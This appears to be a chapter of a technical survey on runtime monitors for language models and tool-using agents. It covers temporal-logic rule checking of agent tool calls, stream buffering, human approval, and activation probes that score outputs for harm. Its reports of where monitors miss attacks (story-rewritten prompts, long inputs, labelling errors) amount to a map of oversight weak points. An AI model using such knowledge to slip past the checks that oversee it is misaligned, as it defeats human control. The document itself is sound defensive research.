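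*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses metric first-order temporal logic, which adds both names and time limits. The researchers replayed recorded runs of GPT-4o from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, through an existing monitor, MonPoly. They began with five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something or moving money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals because the user gives only one instruction, at the start. Each rule therefore banned a type of action outright, which a list of keywords would have done equally well.

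In the banking tasks, checking payees' names reduced false alarms more than it reduced detections. Flagging every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks and flagged 44% of harmless runs. Flagging only transfers to payees who had not appeared in the account's records caught 70.0% of successful attacks and flagged 24% of harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless runs, but the narrower rule also removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless banking runs by many models.

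A rule can include a time limit so that consent expires. In another of the study's rules, an agent may export data only if the user has consented within the past 24 hours. MonPoly allowed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one 48 hours after, unless the user had consented again in the meantime. The researchers wrote the logs for this test themselves because none of the three attack benchmarks they examined recorded real times.

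Some rules concern the values inside a tool call. Anand and colleagues' travel agent may book business class only if it has established an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. They check such conditions with a constraint solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. *VIGIL* (2026) turns every enforcement decision into one solver query, which also identifies the call that breaks the rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* runs a solver while the model is writing its tool call, so the software can back up and choose a call that follows the rules.

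Rates are harder to express in temporal logic. An operator might want an alert if more than 1% of a monitor's verdicts on harmless responses over the past day were false alarms. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, note that past-time LTL can't state a false-positive rate over a rolling window. It has operators for order but none for counting or division. For a fixed window of 1,000 responses, a formula could in principle list every acceptable pattern of alarms, but it would be too long to be practical. For a day with no limit on traffic, no formula would work, because an LTL monitor has a fixed amount of memory and the counts can grow without limit. Logics with aggregation can compute such a rate, as can stream languages like TeSSLa and RTLola, which calculate running numbers from incoming events, but somebody still has to determine which alarms were false.

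### Do these monitors work on agents?

A monitor can instead give a language model the log and the rules and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with their own method on agents that delivered parcels, cooked meals and carried out science tasks in simulations, under rules such as "deliver package 3 before package 2". Even with a small model as the labeller, progression found violations more accurately than the largest models did as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels didn't reliably help, so much of their difficulty lay in reasoning about the order of events.

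The researchers then tested this reasoning on artificial traces. Smaller models started to have trouble recognising that B came after A when about ten steps separated them, and at longer distances they did little better than guessing. The strongest models recognised this simple pattern at gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but they also became less accurate as the gap grew when the rule had sixteen possible paths.

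These results may exaggerate the advantage of formal monitors today. The judges included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and current models are much stronger. The simulations also used the progression monitor itself, given perfect labels, to generate the correct answers. That is reasonable for rules with an exact meaning, but it penalises a judge that interpreted the English wording differently. The advantage in overhead is likely to last longer, since labelling one event is easier than judging a whole log.

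Anand and colleagues tested whether a formal monitor makes agents follow procedures more reliably. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. With their monitor, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 34% to 61% on airline tasks and from 21% to 40% on retail tasks. The monitor also suggests a permitted next step, so blocking bad calls accounts for only part of the gain. Labelling with GPT-4.1, the most expensive option they tried, cost between 0.3 and 1.2 US cents per task.

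In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) check each proposed tool call before it runs, but wait until the end to check rules about what must eventually happen. Their monitor blocked a violating call and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. This improved compliance in five of the seven models they tested, while two strong models did slightly worse.

### How labelling errors reach the verdict

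Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are sound if the labels are perfect. With imperfect labels, the effect of an error depends on the rule and on what has already happened in the run. If the labeller misses the customer's withdrawal, the monitor will allow every later upload, even if the labeller detects each one. If the labeller wrongly detects a withdrawal, the monitor will block every legitimate upload for the rest of the run. An error on *send* matters only after a withdrawal, when a missed label lets one upload through and a false label raises a false alarm. For this rule, a developer should therefore put most of the labelling effort into *withdraw*, and could have the agent ask the customer to confirm when a message is unclear.

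The labellers that Alamdari and colleagues tested were right 98% to 99% of the time in the cooking and science simulations, except for one small model that scored 87% in cooking. Even an error rate of 1% to 2% adds up over a long run. In the parcel simulation, every model scored between 77% and 79%. The largest scored only about one percentage point higher than the smallest, which suggests that a bigger labeller does not always fix low accuracy.

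Simple code makes labelling errors too. In the AgentDojo replay, one of the keywords for recognising approvals was "ack", which also matched the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and slightly reduced false alarms. When the researchers tried four ways of assigning tools to risk categories, without changing the rules, detection ranged from 69% to 80% and the share of harmless runs flagged from 26% to 44%.

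Accurate labels can also omit information the rule needs. Ferrando proves that a monitor can give exact answers from labels only if any two histories with the same labels require the same verdict. Even discarding irrelevant events can break this condition. If a rule requires approval within the last six steps, and the labeller drops the diagnostic steps that followed the approval, an old approval will look recent.

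A second monitor that reads the original material can catch some of these errors. Ferrando ran a temporal monitor, which received only labels, alongside a simple program that read the text and destination of each outgoing report. Across seven scripted scenarios with six unsafe requests, each monitor alone let two through, and together they let through none. For example, the temporal monitor missed a report that contained a secret key but was labeled "no secret", and the simple program caught it by finding the key in the text.

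## Choosing what happens when the monitor fires

A monitor can detect a violation without being able to prevent it. Prevention depends on what the software can still do when the verdict arrives. For example, if a monitor finds a secret key in a report that an agent has already sent, the company can only change the key.

### Monitors that can only halt

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that see each step a program is about to take and can respond only by halting the program. It shows that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where every violation happens at a specific step and cannot be undone by any later step.

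Halting an agent can't reliably enforce every rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent must eventually send a confirmation after every payment. When the agent is about to pay, the monitor can't tell whether a confirmation will follow. If it halts the agent, it may ruin a run that would have obeyed the rule. If it allows the payment and the agent then stops without confirming, halting can't supply the missing message. Safety properties avoid this problem because the run obeys the rule until the bad step, so halting just before that step leaves a compliant run.

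Schneider describes these monitors as security automata, which run alongside the program. One example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. It has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. The monitor checks each proposed step against the automaton and halts the program if the current state has no transition for that step. The consent rule works the same way, with the customer's withdrawal of consent in place of the file read.

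### Monitors that can hold actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than halt the agent. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, model such monitors as edit automata, which can suppress an action or insert one. For the payment rule, the monitor intercepts the payment and lets the agent carry on as if it had gone through. The monitor releases both the payment and the confirmation once the agent sends the confirmation, and if the agent never sends it, the money stays in the account.

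An edit automaton can enforce any rule that software can check on a finished run, provided that every run ends, as language-model responses do, and that an empty run obeys the rule. To enforce "any answer must cite a source", the automaton can hold the response until a citation appears and then release everything. If the response ends without a citation, the user gets nothing. A monitor that could only halt the run would have to release text before a citation appears, with no guarantee that one will.

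Holding an action works only if the program can continue without the action's real result. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and wait to see what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come. Many tool calls have the same problem. Ray therefore assumes that a monitor must allow or block each irreversible call when the agent proposes it, and proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

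### Actions a monitor can only observe

There are even some safety properties that a monitor can't enforce. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One of their rules forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can refuse the next login, so it can enforce the rule. Another rule requires the system to deliver every request within three time units. The violation happens when the clock ticks, which the monitor can't prevent, so it can't enforce this rule.

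For the same reason, a monitor can't enforce the one-hour deadline for replying to customers by blocking the agent.

When a model streams text, the software shows each token to the user after the model generates it. A monitor that reads the token after generation can still prevent its display, but only if the software waits for the verdict. Once the user has seen the token, halting or editing the stream can't undo that, and even if the app clears the screen, the user may already have copied the text.

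Commercial services offer both arrangements. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which checks each chunk of text before showing it, and an asynchronous mode, which shows text immediately and blocks only what comes after an alarm. The asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information, because the user may see it before the check finishes. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a similar choice for its guardrail software. Both companies make the slower, safer mode the default.

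### The possible responses to an alarm

| Response | What it can prevent | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Nothing in this response | Someone's time, if anyone investigates |
| Stop the response | Any text not yet shown | The user loses the rest of the answer |
| Replace the rest with a refusal | Any text not yet shown | The same, but the user gets an explanation |
| Hold the text for another check | Any text still held, if the check fails | A short wait |
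| Pause for human review | Anything still held, if the reviewer rejects it | A longer wait and a reviewer's attention |

Logging suits a new monitor whose false-alarm rate nobody knows yet. It can also help the operator find repeat offenders.

Replacing the rest of a response with a refusal prevents no more harm than stopping the response. The refusal is mainly a courtesy to users, because text that breaks off mid-sentence looks like a fault. Developers who build on someone else's model also have to handle responses that stop early. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a system for checking whether agents follow their users' instructions, warns that an error can arrive after an application has received part of the output.

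### How much text to hold

An output buffer holds each token until a set number of the tokens after it have passed the monitor's check. If a model generates 50 tokens per second and that number is 25, the user waits an extra half-second for the first word, and the text then appears at its normal speed. Once the complete response passes its last check, the software releases the remaining tokens together, so the full answer arrives no later than it would have without the buffer.

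In general, holding *B* tokens at a speed of *r* tokens per second delays the first word by

*B* / *r* seconds.

If the alarm comes *d* tokens after the harm begins, the number of harmful tokens the user sees is

max(0, *d* − *B*).

A 25-token buffer therefore keeps the user from seeing any harmful text that the monitor catches within 25 tokens. The next table shows what happens at 50 tokens per second if the monitor fires 40 tokens after the harmful text begins.

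| Tokens held | Extra wait for the first word | Harmful tokens shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 40 |
| 25 | 0.5 seconds | 15 |
| 50 | 1 second | 0 |
| All 400 tokens of a response | About 8 seconds | 0 |

Fifteen tokens is about a dozen words, which is enough to contain a password. Holding more than 50 tokens has no added benefit in this example, but a slower alarm would need a larger buffer. The monitor's computing time adds to the delay, so a verdict that takes 100 milliseconds raises the half-second delay to 0.6 seconds. With a faster model, the same buffer causes less delay. At 200 tokens per second, holding 25 tokens delays the output by an eighth of a second.

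A buffer also changes which alarms count as late. *Predict, Don't React* classifies each alarm as on time, late or missed, according to where the harm appears in the response. With a 25-token buffer, an alarm that is 20 tokens late still comes in time to protect the user.

Products often hold text in chunks, which gives less protection than a sliding buffer of the same size. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) lists a default checking interval of 50 characters, or about 12 tokens of English. If each chunk is released as soon as it passes, harmful text that starts in the chunk's last word reaches the user before the monitor has read what follows. A sliding buffer holds each token until the monitor has read a fixed number of tokens after it.

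*SentGuard* instead holds back whole sentences, so its monitor never has to classify a partial one. The monitor checks each sentence while the model writes the next, so the user should notice a wait only at the start. It caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences but also flagged 7.41% of safe ones. The test sets included harmless material that resembles harmful material, so the false-positive rate may well be lower on ordinary traffic. If it isn't, stopping every flagged response would be hard to justify.

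For exact patterns, the software can withhold the chunk that would complete a violation, without reading ahead. Each rule in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* forbids two text patterns from appearing in the same response, and the software checks every chunk before releasing it. In 101,653 test cases run by the company that makes the system, the software's decisions always matched those from rescanning the whole text.

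Even so, when a rule forbids a combination, such as a patient's name with a diagnosis, the user may see the name before the software withholds the diagnosis. The system also blocks a chunk that ends in a forbidden word, even if the next letter would have made it a different, permitted word. Holding back one more character would avoid that false alarm.

### Checking an agent before it acts

A good time to check an agent's tool call is just before it runs. The model writes the call as text, which has no effect until the software runs it. Blocking a command to delete a database at this point protects data that may be lost once the command runs. The software has to collect the whole command before running it, so the monitor can judge a complete action. The agent usually has to wait for the result anyway, and a quick check makes that wait only slightly longer.

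OpenAI's misalignment monitor reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent continues to run. It can stop a conversation, but OpenAI warns that an action may finish before the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping doesn't undo it. Developers therefore still need human approval for consequential actions. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends reviewing every proposed tool call before it runs, pausing unclear ones for a person to check, and refusing to proceed if no review is available.

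Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that runs before the company's coding agent acts. The check skips actions that only read files and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review through version control. A classifier evaluates the rest, including shell commands and web requests. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route.

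Letting the agent continue makes false alarms much cheaper. On 10,000 real tool calls, Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session with 200 harmless calls is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

If every alarm ended the session, false alarms would end more than half of such sessions. As it is, a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions in a small set of 52 real cases, so users still need other protection for important systems.

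Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. After a block, one agent might give up while another tries a different harmful action. Ray proves that records of unguarded runs can't always show which will happen, even if the developer knows the monitor's error rates exactly. To find out, the developer has to test the agent with blocking switched on.

Ray ran such a test, with 949 runs per condition. A strict monitor blocked 78% of tool calls and reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of runs, but the agent's success rate on its tasks fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter monitor blocked 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24.3%, but attacks succeeded in 3.2% of runs, a reduction too small to rule out chance.

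Blocking can also help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small pieces of code to check tool calls against a database, and found that this could raise task success by preventing changes that would have made the task impossible. An accurate check on a few irreversible actions is probably a better starting point than an oversensitive classifier on every action.

### When to ask a person

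Human review of alarms becomes unreliable when people have to approve too much, because they stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen at least 50 requests rejected only about 5%. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the decline suggests that an operator should save human review for a few serious cases. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

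The reviewer also needs enough information to decide. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that when a chat is paused, users can read the monitor's findings and, in some cases, let the chat continue. If OpenAI can't provide those details, the chat ends permanently, and the company advises users to check the work the agent has already done.

### Wrong stops and wrong delays

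Suppose a service produces a million harmless responses a day and its monitor flags 1% of them. If every alarm stops the response, the service loses 10,000 harmless responses. If every alarm instead triggers a two-second check that correctly clears 95% of them, 9,500 responses arrive two seconds late and the service loses 500. The checks add about five and a half hours of waiting in total, across 10,000 responses. Because a wrong delay does much less harm than a wrong stop, an operator can set a lower threshold of suspicion for delaying a response than for stopping one.

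OpenAI's *Safety checks* calls delayed streaming an "initial, lower-consequence intervention" for users who may be breaking its rules. The software holds the response during additional checks and shows no tokens if the checks fail. For a high-confidence violation, OpenAI can block the user's identifier, but it says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier. Wrongly blocking a user is far more serious than delaying an answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a delay doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules, and explains how to report repeated mistakes.

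Delays can sometimes do harm. A share order held for ten minutes may go through at a different price, and an agent handling an emergency may not be able to wait that long. For ordinary text, a brief wait is usually tolerable, and an operator can buffer every response briefly and hold suspicious ones for longer. The brief buffer matters because a response may start to look suspicious only halfway through, and a longer hold that begins then can't protect text the user has already seen.

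## Building a monitor that reads activations

The software needs a new score each time the model produces a token so that it can hold or stop a response at the right moment. A probe can compute that score with little compute. The formula for a basic probe fits on one line, and most of the difficulty is in training it.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

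*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *h*ₜ + *b*)

- *h*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*. In Beam, each layer supplies 5,120 numbers per token.
- *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The dot means that the probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.
- *b* is a single number that raises or lowers every score by the same amount before the conversion.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts the total.

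The total in brackets is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a score of 50%, a logit of 3 gives 95%, and a logit of −3 gives 5%.

To train the probe, a developer runs labelled examples through the monitored model and records the activations. Software then adjusts *w* and *b* to reduce the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is −log *p* for a harmful example and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, where *p* is the score. For a harmful example, a score of 95% adds about 0.05 to the loss, and a score of 5% adds about 3. The monitored model doesn't change during training.

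### One label, hundreds of prefixes

Labels usually cover a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every prefix of it. Suppose two responses about pesticides open with the same paragraph on how certain chemicals affect insects. One goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the other explains how to wash vegetables. The developer labels the first harmful and the second harmless.

If training applies each example's label to all its tokens, the shared paragraph appears once as harmful and once as harmless. If the probe gives it a score of *p*, the two appearances add −log *p* − log(1 − *p*) to the loss, which is smallest when *p* is 50%. The ordinary loss therefore pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for a harmless paragraph. In a streaming monitor, that could set off a false alarm before the advice on vegetables begins.

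Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who built the probe for *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made two changes to the training. They began by averaging the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If a history essay mentions sarin once, the probe might output a logit of 8 at that word and −4 at each of the fifteen tokens before it. The average over these 16 tokens is −3.25, so the probe still classifies the passage as harmless. To get a high average, the probe has to detect signs of harm across a run of tokens. Training skips the first 15 positions of a response, which don't have a full window yet, unless the whole response is shorter than a full window.

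They also changed how much each position counts towards the loss. The loss for one exchange is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy at each position, with weights

*a*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ / *τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ / *τ*),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all positions. A position with a high averaged logit gets a large weight, and one with a negative logit gets almost none. The temperature *τ* controls how uneven the weights are. Close to zero, only the highest-scoring position counts, and at very large values all positions count equally. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set it to 1.

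Suppose the averaged logits at three points in the nerve-agent response are −4, −4 and 3, and the last point is in the dangerous part. The weights are then 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. The low scores on the opening paragraph add almost nothing to the loss, so training no longer pushes them up to 50%.

If the harmless response produced the same three logits, the mistaken 3 would again get 99.8% of the weight, but it would now add about 3 to the loss. Training therefore strongly corrects confident false alarms, which suits streaming because a single alarm can end a response. Weighting positions by the logit's absolute value wouldn't work, because it would also penalize confident, correct "harmless" scores at the start of a harmful response.

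Once the probe is in use, the software replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average:

*m*ₜ = *α* *z*ₜ + (1 − *α*) *m*ₜ₋₁

Each new average mixes the latest score with the previous average, and *α* sets the weight of the latest score. The software stores only one number per conversation, while a 16-token window needs the last 16 scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues didn't try training with the moving average, because the window was easy to implement and already worked well. Both kinds of averaging delay the alarm somewhat.

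The loss still contains no information about where the harm begins. The probe's own scores determine the weights, so the probe can learn to detect whichever part of a harmful response is easiest to recognise, even if that part comes late.

### What each change contributes

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested these choices on probes for Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared attack success rates, or how often a harmful answer got through without an alarm.

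The probe with neither averaging nor weighting missed the most attacks. Averaging and weighting each helped on their own, and using both worked best. Windows of around 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones.

The weighted loss also beat one that uses the highest score so far as the probe's prediction for the exchange. With the highest-score loss, only the highest-scoring token affects each training update, which can make it hard for the probe to improve. This is a drawback even though the loss seems well suited to streaming, where one high score is enough to stop a response. Starting with the ordinary loss and moving gradually to the highest-score version still did worse than the weighted loss.

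The best probe read every layer of the model and had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. An all-layer probe is still linear. It joins the activations from all the layers into one list and learns a weight for each entry, so a probe for a model with 50 layers of 5,000 numbers each would have 250,000 weights.

The 1.4% comes from recorded attacks, so nobody was adjusting prompts to get past this probe. An attack also counted as blocked if the alarm came at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, and setting the threshold on ordinary chat could easily hide this weakness.

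Other developers have built useful probes that read a single layer. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of Gemini, and Alfano and colleagues tried three positions in Beam and chose the input to layer 26. Neither group tested an all-layer probe, so their results don't contradict the finding for Claude.

Training data is easier to store if the probe reads activations from only one layer. At two bytes per number, a layer of 5,000 activations takes 10 kilobytes per token, and 50 such layers take 500 kilobytes. For a hundred thousand responses of 1,000 tokens each, that comes to one terabyte for a single layer and 50 terabytes for all 50. Kramár and colleagues saved their activations to disk to try many probe designs quickly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations during training than to move so much data, and they trained several probes at once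 on each fresh batch.

### Kelp's single switch from harmless to harmful

A loss can instead include an assumption about when harm occurs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, assume that a response starts harmless and may turn harmful once. They too have only one label per response. Their loss adds a penalty whenever the scores depart from any of four rules:

- The first ten tokens should score as harmless, whatever the label.
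- The last ten tokens should match the response's label.
- The score should change as little as possible from one token to the next.
- The score should not fall.

For a harmful response, these rules favour scores that stay low, rise once and remain high. The developer sets the weight of the last two rules. Unlike the weighted loss for Claude, this loss fixes the scores at both ends of the response, and the probe determines where in between they rise.

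The assumption is reasonable if the software stops a response at the first alarm, since later scores then have no effect. But it mislabels some tokens. It labels the first ten tokens harmless even when a response opens with a dangerous instruction, and it labels "Let me know if you have questions" harmful when that sentence ends a harmful response. The assumption suits agents less well, because an agent may receive a harmful request, refuse it and carry on with legitimate work. Alfano and colleagues want the score to fall after a refusal so that the session can continue.

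Kelp also gives the probe a memory, a short list of numbers that it updates at every token, as a recurrent neural network does. A linear probe, apart from any averaging, scores each token from that token's activations alone. In Kelp, one learned gate controls how much of the old memory the new evidence replaces, and another controls how much the old memory affects the interpretation of that evidence. The memory's starting values come from a summary of the prompt. The monitor has 20 million trainable parameters, far more than a linear probe.

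Li, Wu and colleagues tested the memory and the loss separately, using responses from Qwen3-8B. They counted a response as flagged if any token triggered an alarm. The table gives F1 scores on two sets of safety prompts.

| Version | WildGuard | S-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple probe with ordinary loss | 50% | 78% |
| With memory only | 51% | 90% |
| With Kelp's loss only | 41% | 85% |
| With both | 83% | 92% |

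Adding the memory alone barely raised the WildGuard score, and adding the loss alone lowered it, but adding both raised it by 33 points. This may be because the loss requires the probe's scores to stay high after the harmful passage has ended, which is hard without a record of earlier tokens. We can't tell from this result whether Kelp's loss is better than the weighted one, since neither paper tested the other's.

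### Labelling smaller pieces

Developers can also reduce the problem by labelling smaller pieces of a conversation. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each recorded conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action, and answer a fixed series of policy questions about each one. If the answers didn't settle whether a chunk was harmful, it got no label, though the probe still read it as context. This produced about a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations.

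They then applied the weighted loss from *Constitutional Classifiers++* within each chunk. Each label now covers one request or action, so many fewer harmless tokens share a label with harmful ones.

The test compared otherwise identical probes trained with chunk labels and with one label per session. Scores cover only false-alarm rates up to 10%, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. In one matched pair, the probe trained with chunk labels scored 0.90 at identifying harmful requests, against 0.64 for the probe trained with session labels. For the model's own harmful actions, the scores were 0.86 and 0.61. But the probe trained with session labels was slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.96 against 0.95. Labelling every chunk is therefore worth the expense mainly for an operator who wants to intervene at the right point.

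Memory had a similar effect. With chunk labels for both, a small recurrent probe scored 0.88 at locating harm and a probe without memory scored 0.84. The gap shrank to about 0.01 for whole sessions. The recurrent probe has only about 350,000 trainable parameters, so a useful memory doesn't have to be as large as Kelp's.

Even this probe doesn't locate harm precisely. At the more sensitive of its two settings, it flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in sessions that contained harm elsewhere, but only 0.8% of chunks in entirely harmless sessions. Some of these alarms may have been correct, since many of the chunks seemed harmful when the researchers reviewed them.

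The two groups disagree about how much data a probe needs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used about a quarter of their exchanges and found that more didn't help. Alfano and colleagues' probe was still improving at a million chunks. With 10,000 chunks, their memoryless probe did about as well as the recurrent one, but it gained less from additional data, so a simple linear probe may stop improving sooner.

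### Why probes fail on long prompts

A probe can work well on short conversations and miss nearly everything it should detect in long ones. Kramár and colleagues found this while building probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitored prompts rather than outputs, so each had to combine information from all of a prompt's tokens into one score. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request appeared before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code.

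A mean probe gives each token a linear score and averages the scores over the whole prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to count more heavily. It first passes each token's activations through a small neural network, giving a shorter list *y*ⱼ, and then computes

*A* = Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ)(*v* · *y*ⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *y*ⱼ).

The learned list *v* gives each token a harm score, and the learned list *q* determines how much that score counts. Several such pairs, called heads, can detect different patterns, and the probe adds up their results. Updating an attention probe takes little compute, because the software can keep running totals for the fraction's numerator and denominator and add each new token's contribution to both.

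Neither average works well if the harmful passage is a tiny part of the prompt. Take a harmful request of 100 tokens, and assume that an attention probe counts each of them 150 times as heavily as an ordinary token. The request's share of the total weight would be:

| Length of the whole prompt | Mean probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 20% | 97% |
| 900,000 tokens | 0.01% | 1.6% |

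The attention probe has learned the right thing to look for, but the ordinary tokens outweigh the harmful ones through sheer numbers.

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe takes the highest harm score that each head gives to any token and adds up those maximums, so ordinary code can't dilute the result, however much of it there is. But a single misleading token can cause a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of getting a very high score, about 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would contain at least one such token.

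The design they selected, the max of rolling means, takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. A short harmful request can still stand out, but a single odd token has less effect. They also tested an exponential moving average, using its highest value anywhere in the prompt.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
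| Mean linear | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The researchers set each probe's threshold on short prompts, as a developer without long examples would have to do. On long prompts, the mean and attention probes rarely raised any alarms, so they raised almost no false ones. The moving average and MultiMax probes caught nearly every attack but flagged far too much ordinary code. A twenty-head version of MultiMax flagged 82% of the harmless prompts.

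Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed the problem and gave slightly better results than the selected design, but it raised the training cost 22-fold. The activations for so many tokens don't fit in the training processors' memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out. Rolling means gave most of the benefit without that expense, which matters to a team that wants to try dozens of designs.

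An automated search gave some independent support for using maximums. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 variations on the attention probe. The search arrived at designs much like MultiMax, and the best of these missed 4.76% of long attacks. Unlike the ordinary training, the search received feedback from some long prompts.

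The plain attention probe may still be a good choice if a service limits prompt length. It did as well as the more elaborate designs on twelve public classification tasks, where the test examples resembled the training examples.

Long prompts caused some of the misses, but the selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Several of the leading designs performed too similarly for the study to rank them, so its clearest lesson is to avoid averaging over a whole long prompt.

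Anthropic's probe probably raises fewer false alarms than the version from Kramár and colleagues, which had a false-alarm rate of 13.55%. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs as a mean probe and added the moving average only afterwards. Training a mean probe does little to penalise a single high score in a harmless prompt, whereas Anthropic's weighted loss penalises such scores directly. It is unclear how much this helps on very long inputs, because Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cut their test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens.

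Rolling means could in principle run on responses too, since each window needs only the latest ten tokens. Kramár and colleagues didn't test this and name monitoring outputs as future work.

### Retraining the final layer

A monitor can also reuse most of the model's computation and add a larger trained part than a probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tried this at Anthropic a year before the production system. They retrained a copy of the final layer of a Claude 3 Sonnet model to detect requests about biological weapons. The copy and the original layer both use the output of the earlier layers, but only the original produces answers, so the monitor can't affect what users receive.

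After the prompt, the monitor adds a question about whether the conversation contains harmful biological information, and the retrained layer completes the answer with "harmful" or "not". The training data consisted of about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them harmful.

This monitor performed about as well as a separate classifier that uses a quarter of the main model's computation, and nearly as well as retraining the whole model. A linear probe with a moving average performed about as well as a classifier between 2% and 9% of the main model's size. A mean probe did worse than even the smallest classifier, which was 0.6% of the main model's size.

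Retraining the last two, four, eight or sixteen layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. The layers below may already supply most of what the classifier needs. That would fit the researchers' earlier finding that linear probes worked well at almost every layer.

The one-layer monitor matched separate classifiers on unfamiliar attacks but did worse than they did on examples like its training data. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that building on a larger model helped it handle new material. A developer who compared the monitors only on examples like the training data could therefore reject the better one.

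The experiment covered only prompts, and its attacks came from people targeting other systems. This monitor would also be more awkward than a probe to use during a response. The added question has to pass through the whole model, so the software would presumably have to process it again at each check, whereas the model produces a probe's input automatically as it processes each token.

### Access and retraining

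Like a probe, a retrained layer needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model can use either one only if the provider offers to run it. A probe must also read the same kind of activations it was trained on. If the software mistakenly feeds layer 27 to a probe trained on layer 26, the probe will still produce scores without any error message, but those scores may mean nothing. *Undercurrent* guards against this by saving each probe with a record of the layer, activation type and token position it was trained on. The tool then uses that record to select the probe's input in deployment.

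If the model changes, the developer has to retrain the probe. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compared probes for Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Each worked well on its own model, but the cosine similarity between the weights of any two probes was below 0.02, where 1 means the weights point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated.

The models may still represent harm in similar ways, because different models have no reason to store the same information in the same positions. Even two random lists of about 4,000 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016. The result confirms that a developer can't copy a probe's weights from one model to another. An update to the same model may change the activations less, but the developer still has to test whether the old probe works.

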